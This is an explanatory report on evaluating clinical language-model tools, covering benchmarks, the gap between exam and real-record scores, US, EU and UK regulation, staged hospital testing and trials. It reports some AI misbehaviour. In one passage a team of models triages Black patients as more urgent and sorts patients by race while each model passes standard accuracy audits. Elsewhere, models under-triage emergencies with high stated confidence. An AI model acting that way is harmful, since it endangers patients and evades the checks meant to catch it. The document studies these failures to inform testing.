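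The usual way to prevent contamination is to keep the test questions private. MedHELM does this with 14 of its 37 benchmarks, and its developers run submitted models in their own secure environment. Comparing scores on public and private questions can also reveal contamination, provided the two sets are equally hard. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes. A hospital can get much of the same protection by writing tests from its own recent records, which no model could have seen unless the hospital or a supplier had shared them.

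### Few tests use real records

MedHELM cites a review that found only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care used real patient records, while 64% concentrated on licensing exams and diagnosis. Real records are full of abbreviations, contradictions and copied text, whereas invented cases usually contain little beyond the facts needed to solve them.

Models can score much lower on more realistic material than on medical exams. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) describes BRIDGE, a benchmark from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, on which the best model scored 44.8%, although top models reach about 92 on medical exams. The gap is hard to interpret because BRIDGE covers many kinds of task, and 45% on one kind may be as good as 90% on another. Medical Economics reports that BRIDGE's text comes from health records,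 case reports and consultations, but MedHELM's developers write that it does not use real patient records.

MedHELM's results suggest that the type of task affects scores at least as much as how realistic the test data is. Models scored 0.74 to 0.85 on writing clinical notes and 0.53 to 0.63 on administrative work, although both categories include real records. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, because a jury of language models graded the notes, while many administrative tasks had a single correct answer.

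The NOHARM benchmark counts how often a model gives harmful advice on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor consulted a specialist. This is closer to what a hospital needs to know than an exam score, which doesn't show how often a model makes severe errors. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that the best of 31 models made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases and the worst made more than 40. With so few cases, the difference between 12 and 15 is too small to be meaningful, but the difference between 15 and 40 is large enough to guide a choice of model.

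Few researchers test on real records, perhaps because they have to protect patients' privacy and often cannot share the test with anyone who wants to check it. Hospitals probably need to test systems on invented cases to find out what makes them fail, and on real records to find out how often they do.

### A test of the model is not a test of the product

Hospitals and doctors buy products, but most benchmarks test the models on their own. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes an exception, a study in *Nature Medicine* by researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin. They compared two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models:

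| System | MedQA (500 questions) | HealthBench (500 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

Claude ranked above OpenEvidence on MedQA by getting three more questions right, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap on HealthBench is much wider, but that test may suit some systems better than others. MedHELM's developers point out that HealthBench rewards exhaustive, cautious replies of the kind a patient might want from an advice line. A product designed to give busy doctors short answers would lose marks for brevity. OpenAI, whose model came first on HealthBench, also created the test.

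A third test addresses some of these objections. Twelve clinicians reviewed replies to 100 questions that physicians had asked language models in practice, without knowing which system had written each reply. The general models did best again, and the two clinical products did about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google search. This makes it hard to argue that the specialised products give better answers overall. They may still have advantages that the study did not measure, such as making it easier for a doctor to trace a claim to its source. None of the three tests covered fairness or privacy, so the results do not justify pasting patient records into a general chatbot.

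Other products, such as ChatGPT for Clinicians, have done better than the model alone. Diaz (2026) reports in *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* that Google's health agent outperformed Gemini on personal health tasks, but that 17% of the agent's summaries had safety gaps. Building a product around a model can help or hurt, and a buyer can't tell which from the model's benchmark score. The makers of the clinical products in the *Nature Medicine* study do not disclose which models they use, so a buyer could not look up the right score.

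The same problem arises when several models work together. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) gives further results from the *Disparity Laundering* experiment, in which 20 teams of models triaged the same patients with different race labels. In 57 of 60 runs, the team's final decisions were on average more urgent for Black patients, and in the other three there was no difference. The article argues that each model could pass the usual checks on accuracy and group averages while the team still sorted patients by race. This is a good reason to test the whole team. Counterfactual pairs are also worth using, because the individual models had shown the same pattern when the researchers swapped the race label.

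### Most of the evidence is about older models

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) covers 11,628 papers from the medical database PubMed that were published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 296 of them (2.5%) were what the researchers call trial-grade, and 208 of those were observational studies rather than trials. The rest were 84 randomised trials and 4 other clinical trials. Papers on AI agents were the fastest-growing group, but only 7 of 678 were trial-grade.

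They also measured how old the models were by counting, for each paper, the quarters between the release of the newest model named in its title or abstract and the paper's publication. The average rose from 1.33 quarters in early 2023 to 6.08 in the second quarter of 2026 (from about four months to eighteen). Some increase was inevitable, since a model with no new releases gets a quarter older every quarter. If researchers had kept using the same mix of models as in 2023, the average would have reached 10.92 quarters. Their move to newer models offset only a little over half of the ageing.

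The most rigorous studies tested the oldest models. The median randomised trial evaluated a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints. About 62% of the trials tested a model family its developer had discontinued. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this lag to the choice of model rather than the length of trials, because among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other papers.

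Their method does not support that conclusion. When a paper names only a model family, such as GPT-4, they assume it used the latest version available when the paper came out. A trial that tested the first GPT-4 in 2023 and was published two years later would be recorded as using a much newer version, which would hide the delay. A long trial is also more likely to end after its model has been discontinued, and the model would then count as a discontinued choice even if it was the best one available at the start. Choosing a newer model would help, but trials probably lag partly because they take a long time. The real lag is likely to be longer than the published figures, at least for papers that give only a family name.

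Only half of the randomised trials gave a version number, date or similar detail, according to the same paper. This figure also comes from titles and abstracts, so some of the other trials may give the version in the full text.

The best way to deal with old evidence is to rerun the same benchmarks on newer models. Running all of MedHELM cost between $805 and $1,850 per model, which is little compared with the price of a hospital system. Earlier results show which faults to look for, and a new run shows whether they are still there. Trials with patients, however, can't be repeated quickly each time a supplier updates its model.

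Most tests of more recent models are narrow. Freyer and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol in October 2026, but on exam questions. *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots* (Yesil, 2026) describes a safety test of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B, which did best among ten model families in a first round. The models answered questions that parents might ask about children's eyesight and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and two clinicians judged the replies without knowing which model had written them. The models recommended the right course of action in 477 of 480 replies to standard questions and 339 of 360 replies in more complex scenarios.

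Serious safety failures were rare and clustered. All 8 in the first set came from two groups of similar prompts, and all 13 in the second came from two scenarios. If the researchers had left out those prompts and scenarios, they would have found no serious failures. A hospital that reruns an old benchmark on a new model could miss failures in the same way, because the new model may fail on questions the benchmark never included.

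## What does the law require before a system is used on patients?

A US hospital can legally start using some language-model tools that nobody has tested with misspelled notes, counterfactual pairs or planted patients. As of December 2026, most of the relevant rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom require documentation. A few require tests, but the developer usually chooses the test and the pass mark. In the table, "nothing" means a rule has no specific requirement.

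| Rule | Robustness | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: review of medical devices | Test, chosen by the developer | Results by patient group, recommended | Evidence on security |
| US: conditions for decision support that is not a device | Document | Document | Nothing |
| US: anti-discrimination rule (Section 1557) | Nothing | "Reasonable efforts", no set test | Nothing |
| US: health data rules (HIPAA) | Nothing | Nothing | Document and periodic evaluation |
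| US: AI labels in certified record software, until December 28, 2026 | Document | Document | Document |
| EU and UK: medical device law | Test, chosen by the developer | Nothing | Evidence on security |
| EU: AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Test, with a pass mark set by the developer | Check of the data for bias | Protection against attacks that extract data |
| EU: data protection law | Nothing | Nothing | Document, plus evidence if the developer calls the model anonymous |
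| England: NHS clinical safety standards | Document | Document, if unequal care is a listed hazard | Nothing |

### When US decision support is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and some software counts as a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that is not legally binding, sets out four conditions from a 2016 law. Decision support escapes device status only if it meets all of them:

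1. It does not process medical images, test signals or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. The professional can check the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

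The triage assistant probably meets the first two conditions, because a single heart rate of 104 is medical information, whereas hourly readings would be a pattern. It almost certainly fails the fourth, because the FDA assumes that a professional making an urgent decision has too little time to check the reasoning. People also rely too much on automated suggestions, especially under time pressure.

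None of the guidance's examples involves software that assigns an Emergency Severity Index level, but several are close. Software is a device if it uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should be moved to a major centre, or if it uses reported heart tracings and blood results to identify possible heart attacks. Urgency alone can change how FDA treats a product. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on a tool that uses weight, smoking and similar facts to predict future heart problems, but it does intend to enforce them if the tool predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours.

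For less urgent decisions, good documentation can keep software out of device review. FDA recommends describing the data behind the software, its results in clinical studies and any patient groups in which performance is untested or highly variable. The output should also flag missing or corrupted inputs. One example in the guidance is breast-screening software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It still counts as a device, partly because its label omits details such as patients' ethnicity and whether the validation cases were separate from the training cases. A vendor that builds on a commercial language model may be unable to write an adequate label, since most model developers don't publish their training data.

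The visit-note tool is harder to classify. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says FDA has signalled that some clinical documentation software is administrative support, but its view of the full range of such tools is unclear. A tool that only turns a conversation into a note is probably not a device. If it also suggests a diagnosis, it has to meet the four conditions to avoid being a device. If it analyses the sound of a cough to diagnose bronchitis, it is a device.

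Classifying a language model as a medical device does not subject it to a standard test. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommended that developers report results for patient subgroups, but left them to propose and justify their own studies.

### Approving a model change in advance

A device developer normally needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed FDA to authorise changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes each change, its risks, how the developer will test it and the result it must achieve. If the change passes, the developer can release it without another application.

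For the triage assistant, the plan might cover a switch to a newer language model. The developer could commit to running both versions on 3,000 urgent cases and rejecting the new one if it under-triages more patients than the current one. That threshold would be binding, but the developer would have proposed it, and it would apply to only one product. The plan also would not protect against changes outside the developer's control, such as an unannounced update to a hosted model or a hospital's rewrite of the standing prompt.

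### The US anti-discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. A specific duty on decision tools took effect on May 1, 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024). The duty applies to providers that receive Medicare payments, including nearly all US hospitals, but does not apply directly to most software companies.

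The HHS antidiscrimination rule covers both software and paper flowcharts for triage, but only if they relate to clinical decisions, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* explains that a hospital must not discriminate, and must also make reasonable efforts to find tools that use protected traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

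Almost every note the triage assistant reads includes the patient's age and sex, so the hospital has to act, but the rule does not specify how. One hospital might test the assistant on thousands of counterfactual pairs and another might ask the vendor for reassurance, and both could argue that they had made reasonable efforts.

The protected traits also cover only some of the traits researchers have linked to harm. In the UT Southwestern study, models most clearly harmed sick patients whose notes mentioned frequent emergency visits or a psychiatric history. Many psychiatric conditions count as disabilities, but frequent visits are not a protected trait, and neither is being homeless or uninsured. The rule also no longer protects gender identity. A federal court voided the provisions that treated gender identity discrimination as sex discrimination, and HHS announced in June 2026 that it would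 not enforce them, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. The rest of the duty on decision tools still applies.

### The end of federal AI labels

Until December 28, 2026, one US rule requires developers of certified record software to analyse the risks of any predictive tool they supply with it, including those related to robustness, fairness and privacy. The rule does not require the analysis to reach any particular result. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, developers have also had to give users access to 31 facts about each tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule change, lists some of these facts, including who paid for the tool, its training data, its known risks and how well it performs.

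The federal office for health information technology removed both duties in its HTI-5 rule, published on October 28. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress, confirms the rule's effective date. The office had proposed dropping 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. In the end it dropped 14, but it still removed the AI labels.

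Nonalgorithmic reports the office's reasons for removing the labels: clinicians rarely opened them during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the anti-discrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the labels mainly served the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. That objection seems right, because a label that clinicians never open can still inform the purchasing committee. Leaving safety to FDA also doesn't work well for tools that FDA doesn't review as devices.

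Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their contracts, and again at every update, as Nonalgorithmic suggests. This will probably be easier for a large hospital group than for a small rural hospital. Monitoring also becomes the hospital's job, because no federal rule will require the developer to keep checking a predictive tool after installation unless the tool is a medical device.

### US rules on health data

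The privacy and security rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) apply to both the triage assistant and the visit-note tool. A hospital needs a contract with any vendor that handles identifiable records for it. The hospital and the vendor must each analyze their security risks, document that analysis, and periodically evaluate their safeguards. An evaluation could include the leakage tests described earlier, but the rules do not require them.

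A developer that trains a model on notes stripped of the Safe Harbor identifiers has even less to do, because HIPAA does not then require a test for memorisation. HHS finalised changes to the privacy rule in November 2026. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) describes a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records, free transfers to health apps and wider sharing with social services. Easier transfers help patients, but HIPAA generally stops protecting a record once it reaches an app the patient chose, unless the app is run for a hospital or insurer.

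### European Union

Under the EU's medical device regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls in class IIa, or a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent body must therefore assess the triage assistant before it is sold. The developer must provide clinical evidence and show that the software performs reliably and repeatably. The repeatability requirement arguably covers variation between runs, but the regulation does not specifically require perturbation tests or separate results for women and men.

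The AI Act sets further requirements for "high-risk" systems. Before sale, developers must test them against measures and thresholds set in advance. Developers must also make them resilient to errors and inconsistencies, protect them against attacks on confidentiality, and examine their data for bias that could affect health or lead to discrimination. Testing for bias between ethnic groups requires sensitive data, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias.

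The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems on a list of sensitive uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* includes medical devices among those products. The triage assistant seems to belong in both groups, because the list includes emergency patient triage, so its developer should plan for the earlier date. The visit-note tool is not on the list and would be high-risk only if it were a device that needed outside assessment.

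EU data protection law already applies, and it requires a hospital that processes health records on a large scale to assess the risks to patients in writing. In a December 2024 opinion, the EU's data protection board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer that calls its model anonymous has to show that the chance of anyone extracting a person's data from it is insignificant. The board lists resistance to membership inference and to the reproduction of training text as relevant evidence. This comes closer than any of the other rules to requiring memorisation tests. A model trained on de-identified notes could therefore satisfy HIPAA and still need such evidence in Europe.

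### United Kingdom

The UK's 2002 device regulations are based on older EU law and have left much medical software in the lowest risk class, where developers certify their own products. In 2021, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency started a reform programme for software and AI, partly to move riskier software into classes that require an outside check. The programme includes the AI Airlock, in which developers and the regulator try out real products to develop tests and learn what evidence such products need. The Airlock is not mandatory for every product.

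Two National Health Service (NHS) standards apply in England whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the developer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that uses the product. Both organisations must appoint a clinician responsible for safety, keep a log of hazards and write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its use. For the triage assistant, one hazard might be that a misspelled symptom leads to a lower urgency level. The developer would have to rate the hazard's likelihood and severity and describe a safeguard, but DCB0129 would not require a flip rate to support the rating.

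NHS England's 2025 guidance treats note-writing tools that generate summaries as likely medical devices. The visit-note tool could therefore be subject to medical device rules in London but count as administrative support in the United States.

### Two products, one missed heart attack

If the visit-note tool leaves out "sweating" when the man with chest pressure sees his family doctor, and the next clinician relies on the note, the omission could delay his treatment as much as a wrong triage level would.

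| Duty | Triage assistant | Visit-note tool |
|---|---|---|
| US device review | Almost certainly | Probably not, if it only writes notes |
| US duty on decision tools | Yes | Unclear, unless it supports a clinical decision |
| US health data rules | Yes | Yes |
| EU device law | Yes | Depends on whether it does more than record |
| EU high-risk duties | Yes, from December 2027 | Only if it is a device needing outside assessment |
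| NHS safety standards | Yes | Yes |

If the tool left out more symptoms for patients with strong accents, a US hospital could face a discrimination complaint, but the specific duty to look for this problem in advance might not apply. The tool also picks up everything the patient says about relatives and colleagues, so it may collect more private information than the triage assistant. Note-writing is the most common clinical use in Richwine and colleagues' survey, but it gets some of the lightest checks.

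### Should regulators set numbers?

None of these rules sets a maximum flip rate, a maximum gap in under-triage between groups, a minimum number of cases per group, or a maximum leak rate.

Regulators set numerical accuracy thresholds for simpler devices. The FDA recommends that home glucose meters come within 15% of the laboratory value in 95% of readings. Similar thresholds for language models would make products easier to compare and stop developers from picking a pass mark after seeing the results. They would help small hospitals most, since few have a statistician who can judge a vendor's report.

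But a glucose reading has a correct value that a laboratory can check, while experienced nurses often disagree about triage. A flip rate also depends on how many borderline notes the test includes and how much the tester changes them. In EQUITRIAGE, any maximum flip rate that rejected DeepSeek, which was biased against women, would also have rejected Mistral, which showed no sign of a gender effect. A limit on net bias against one group would avoid this mistake, but someone would still have to decide how much bias is acceptable.

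Minimum case numbers are easier to defend because they can be calculated from the developer's claimed failure rate using the rule of three, whichever model the product uses. But they make small groups expensive to include. If a regulator required 750 urgent Somali-speaking patients, a developer might exclude Somali speakers from the product's intended use, and hospitals might use it on them anyway.

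Regulators could instead require developers to publish the number of cases and the upper limit on the failure rate for each group. A hospital would then see that a claim about Somali speakers rested on 12 patients, even if nobody had agreed on a pass mark. In the EU, the first numbers may appear in technical standards. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers delayed the high-risk duties partly so that companies would have standards and guidelines before the duties begin.

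## What evidence would justify clinical use?

The law mostly leaves the tests and pass marks to the developer, so each hospital has to decide what evidence is enough. A system may do well on stored records but fail on live ones, or do well on both and still mislead the nurse who reads its output. The usual approach is to test in stages and let the system influence care only after the safer tests have gone well. A hospital's full programme has more steps than the three levels of evidence McKinney and colleagues describe: tests on past data, silent use on live cases, and a randomised comparison with ordinary care.

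| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | What the system is for, and which failures would rule it out | Whether the system meets it |
| Past records with known outcomes | How often the complete system would have been wrong on the hospital's own patients | How staff would have reacted |
| Robustness, fairness and privacy tests | What makes the system fail | How often those conditions arise |
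| Silent trial | Whether it works on today's live data | How staff will react |
| Supervised pilot | How staff use it and which errors they catch | Rare harms, or whether care improves |
| Controlled comparison | Whether patients do better than without it | Rare harms, unless the trial is huge |
| Monitoring and re-testing | Whether performance has changed | What would have happened without the system |

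### Turning a specification into tests

The specification states who will use the system, on which patients and for what. For the triage assistant, it might state that triage nurses use it to get a suggested urgency level and a two-line history for adults who walk in. Nurses do not use it for children or ambulance arrivals until the hospital has tested it on them. Three failures are unacceptable: suggesting level 4 or 5 for a patient who belongs at level 1 or 2, showing another patient's details, and consistently rating one group as less urgent than equally sick patients from another.

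Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, propose deriving robustness tests from a document like this. They looked at more than 50 biomedical models, including language models, and found no robustness test for 31% of them. For a third, the evidence of robustness was similar scores across several datasets, which is weak because nobody knows how those datasets differ. About 10% had results from outside sites.

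Robustness tests can start from a list of the problems a system is likely to meet in its particular job. Each entry names something that could go wrong and the performance the system must maintain when it does. For example, a pharmacy chatbot for over-the-counter medicines has to cope with typing errors, missing patient information, drug interactions and questions about drugs that do not exist. It may decline to help if the patient withholds too much information, and it must refuse requests for prescription drugs. A tester who starts instead from a mathematical limit, such as a maximum number of changed characters, can spend much of the effort on garbled text that no patient would type.

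Applied to the triage assistant, the method might give these tests:

| Likely problem | What must hold | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse misspells a symptom | Urgent patients stay at level 1 or 2 | Put the staff's own common misspellings into urgent notes |
| The heart rate is missing | The assistant asks for it or picks the more urgent level | Delete it from notes where it matters |
| An old note blames reflux | Chest pressure keeps its level | Add a wrong diagnosis to the history |
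| The patient has come 17 times this year | A sick patient keeps his level | Add the visits to notes of patients who later got worse |
| Two patients share a name | The software opens only the right file | Create invented patients with the same name |

The list includes a test on frequent visits because Jarrett and colleagues found that this detail led models to rank sick patients too low. Xian and colleagues set no pass marks or case numbers, and their examples describe each product only as "extensively tested". A list also covers only the problems someone thought of, so the hospital still needs red-teaming to find others.

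### Example limits for the triage assistant

A pass mark should be based on the harm it would allow. The figures below are illustrations, and a hospital would replace them with its own. Suppose a hospital has 60,000 arrivals a year, of whom 3,000 are urgent (level 1 or 2), and nurses follow half of the assistant's wrong suggestions. Suppose also that the wait seriously harms one in five urgent patients placed at level 4 or 5, and one in 50 of those placed at level 3. Nurses working alone already place 10% of urgent patients at level 3, which seriously harms about six people a year.

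| Stage | Example limit | Harm the limit would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | No suggestion of level 4 or 5 in 900 urgent cases | The true rate could be 0.33%: 10 wrong suggestions a year, 5 followed, 1 patient seriously harmed |
| Robustness | Rewording or misspelling sends at most 1% more urgent patients to level 3 than a plain re-run does | At worst 30 wrong suggestions a year, 15 followed, one serious harm every three years or so |
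| Fairness | A net tilt of at most 1 point against any group | The same rate of harm within that group, since a longer wait does the same damage whatever caused it |
| Privacy | No other patient's details in 60,000 runs with invented patients | The true rate could be 1 in 20,000, or three disclosures a year |
| Silent trial | No level 4 or 5 in 900 live urgent cases, and an answer before the nurse decides in 99% of arrivals | As for past records, plus 30 urgent patients a year whose answer comes too late to help |
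| Pilot | Nurses follow at most half of the wrong suggestions | One serious harm a year from the worst errors. If nurses followed all of them, it would be two |
| Controlled comparison | Under-triage of urgent patients falls from 10% to 7% | 210 patients a year still wait too long, but 90 fewer than before, which prevents about two serious harms |
| Monitoring | A review if three urgent patients get a suggestion of level 4 or 5 in one month | If the error rate doubled from 10 to 20 a year, the rule would take about four months to react |

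Clinicians and patients should judge whether one serious harm a year is acceptable given the tool's benefit. If the tool prevented no harm, even one would be unacceptable. One bad suggestion among the 900 urgent cases would not have to rule out the tool. It would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 0.5%, and the hospital could bring that limit back down by testing around 500 more cases without finding a second.

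### From stored records to live ones

For the test on past records, the hospital has to rebuild what the assistant would have seen at the moment of triage. McKinney and colleagues warn against including information from later care, such as showing a model that is supposed to detect sepsis the antibiotics that doctors have already started. In triage, if the software can search notes from the same visit, it may find the diagnosis that a doctor made three hours later. Using consecutive patients keeps the borderline cases that a hand-picked sample would lose. The test should also define "urgent" partly by what happened next, such as intensive care or emergency surgery within a day, because the urgency levels that nurses assigned contain mistakes.

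In a *silent trial*, the assistant runs in real time for each patient who arrives, but nobody giving care sees the result. This can expose faults that tests on stored records miss, such as vital signs that reach the software ten minutes late. At 250 urgent patients a month, a trial takes nearly four months to include 900 of them.

The difficult cases are those in which the assistant is right and the nurse is wrong. If the assistant suggests level 1 for a patient whom the nurse has sent to the waiting room, someone should review the case. A clinician outside the care team could check the largest disagreements immediately and phone the department when necessary. The trial would then not be completely silent, and the data would be less clean, but prompt care for a sick patient matters more.

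### Do staff catch the errors?

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with a design between a silent trial and a pilot. Community health workers examined patients, drafted care plans, received feedback from a language model and revised the plans. A physician then saw each patient independently, so none of this affected treatment. The physician later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Three academic doctors did the same for some of the patients, using only the written notes.

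The workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The academic doctors preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The workers dropped some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but they added urine and anaemia tests that came back negative and did not detect significantly more illness. A pilot that measures success by having experts read the notes could therefore report an improvement that patients did not experience.

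The workers were also poor at filtering the advice. They followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Experienced triage nurses might do better, since these workers had less training than nurses or doctors in many hospitals and would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. A hospital would have to measure whether its nurses do better before relying on them to filter the advice.

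A model's own confidence ratings may not help reviewers much. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the chatbots' answers came with a high confidence rating, including all 23 that under-triaged an emergency, so a nurse who checked only the less confident answers would have missed all 23 errors.

Staff can also stop using a tool. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a pilot of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in the emergency department of a large hospital. According to the paper's summary in *Nature Medicine*, the system fitted safely into the department's work, but clinicians used it less and less over the four weeks. If few clinicians use a tool during a pilot, its safety record is weak evidence of how safe it would be in widespread use.

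In the triage pilot, nurses could record their own triage level before seeing the assistant's suggestion, which preserves their independent judgement and shows how often the assistant changes it. The hospital could also let the assistant raise the urgency a nurse assigns but never lower it. Wrong suggestions could then not lower the urgency of correctly triaged patients, but over-triage would increase, and nurses might become less careful if they expect a second check. Dangerous suggestions will probably be too rare in a pilot to show how many of them nurses catch. Trainers can measure how many nurses catch by planting wrong suggestions in simulated cases, which would be unethical with real patients.

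### A randomised trial in Nairobi

The strongest evidence on patients' outcomes comes from 16 clinics of Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. The tool sent their notes, without patient identifiers, to GPT-4o and showed them advice as they worked. The protocol, PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), came out a month before the first patient enrolled, so readers can check whether the researchers later switched to a more favourable outcome.

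The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate instead favoured the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because patients were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 assisted patients and 401 unassisted ones, while another contributed 90 and 585. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

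Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract, but later warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. The warning deserves more weight, because only 14 patients in the assisted group and 17 in the other group died or were admitted to hospital. They report that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial also excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment, so it offers little evidence about triage.

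The trial found no sign that the effect varied by age or sex. But with 196 treatment failures in all, and only 136 patients over 55, it could easily have missed a large difference. Its table of patient characteristics covers age, sex, diagnosis and clinic, but not language, ethnicity or income.

Expert reviewers judged that the notes written with the tool more often contained an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The Nigerian result makes this look like weaker evidence of better care.

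An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert. The panel rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases, and the panel judged 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it to be unjustified. Because so little of the advice was unsafe, most of the unjustified decisions probably involved sound advice that the clinician ignored or only partly followed. Clinicians in Nairobi seem to have erred more by trusting the tool too little than by trusting it too much, which is the usual concern in hospitals that rely on human review.

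A trial of the triage assistant could randomise nurses in the same way. Detecting a fall in under-triage from 10% to 7% would take about 2,700 urgent patients, or eleven months at the example hospital, and longer once the analysis allows for differences between nurses. McKinney and colleagues describe why the outcome is difficult to choose. Deaths matter most but have many other causes, while measures the tool affects directly, such as the triage level, matter less in themselves. Time until an urgent patient sees a doctor would be a reasonable compromise.

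### The safety case

A safety case combines this evidence into one argument. It starts with a claim about a stated use, such as "the assistant's errors will seriously harm at most one patient a year", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.33% of urgent patients get a suggestion of level 4 or 5 | Past records and the silent trial | A new model, prompt or patient population |
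| Nurses reject at least half of those suggestions | The pilot and simulated cases | Growing trust in the tool, or a shortage of staff |
| At most one in five patients wrongly sent to level 4 or 5 comes to serious harm | Outcomes of past triage errors | Longer waiting times |

Multiplying the three rates by 3,000 urgent patients gives one serious harm a year. Laying out the argument this way is meant to make it easy to challenge. If the simulation covered only six wrong suggestions, the second claim has almost no support, and the main claim fails however well the model did on its own tests. Xian and colleagues suggest that robustness specifications could improve safety cases by adding to the list of known ways a system can fail.

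The table also shows what to repeat after a change. Evidence for the first claim no longer holds when the model changes, so the hospital repeats the tests on past records and those for robustness, fairness and privacy, then runs the new version silently beside the old one. If the new version's explanations are more persuasive, the hospital repeats the simulations too. Longer waiting times affect only the third claim. For hosted models that change without notice, the hospital could run a fixed set of notes every night and investigate if the levels shift by more than the repeat-run floor.

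Trials are much harder to repeat. The Nairobi trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025 and its results appeared a year later, when GPT-4o was already an old model. Agweyu and colleagues advise treating the result as a benchmark for its time rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. The trial is still useful evidence of how clinicians respond to advice, because their responses probably change more slowly than the models do.

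### ChatGPT Health, tested after release

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that can read a user's medical records, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began the first independent safety evaluation, reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without objective findings such as vital signs and test results. They then tested each of the 60 resulting vignettes in 16 versions that varied race, sex, barriers to care and whether someone played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to answer with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now).

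The model under-triaged 52% of emergencies, a figure that made headlines. This was 33 of 64 answers, which covered only two conditions. For an asthma attack, 28 of 32 answers were not urgent enough, compared with 5 of 32 for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. After a reviewer objected that there were so few emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, and all 128 answers about these were right. Pooling the two sets gives an under-triage rate of 17%, but that is no better as an estimate, because both figures depend on which emergencies the researchers chose.

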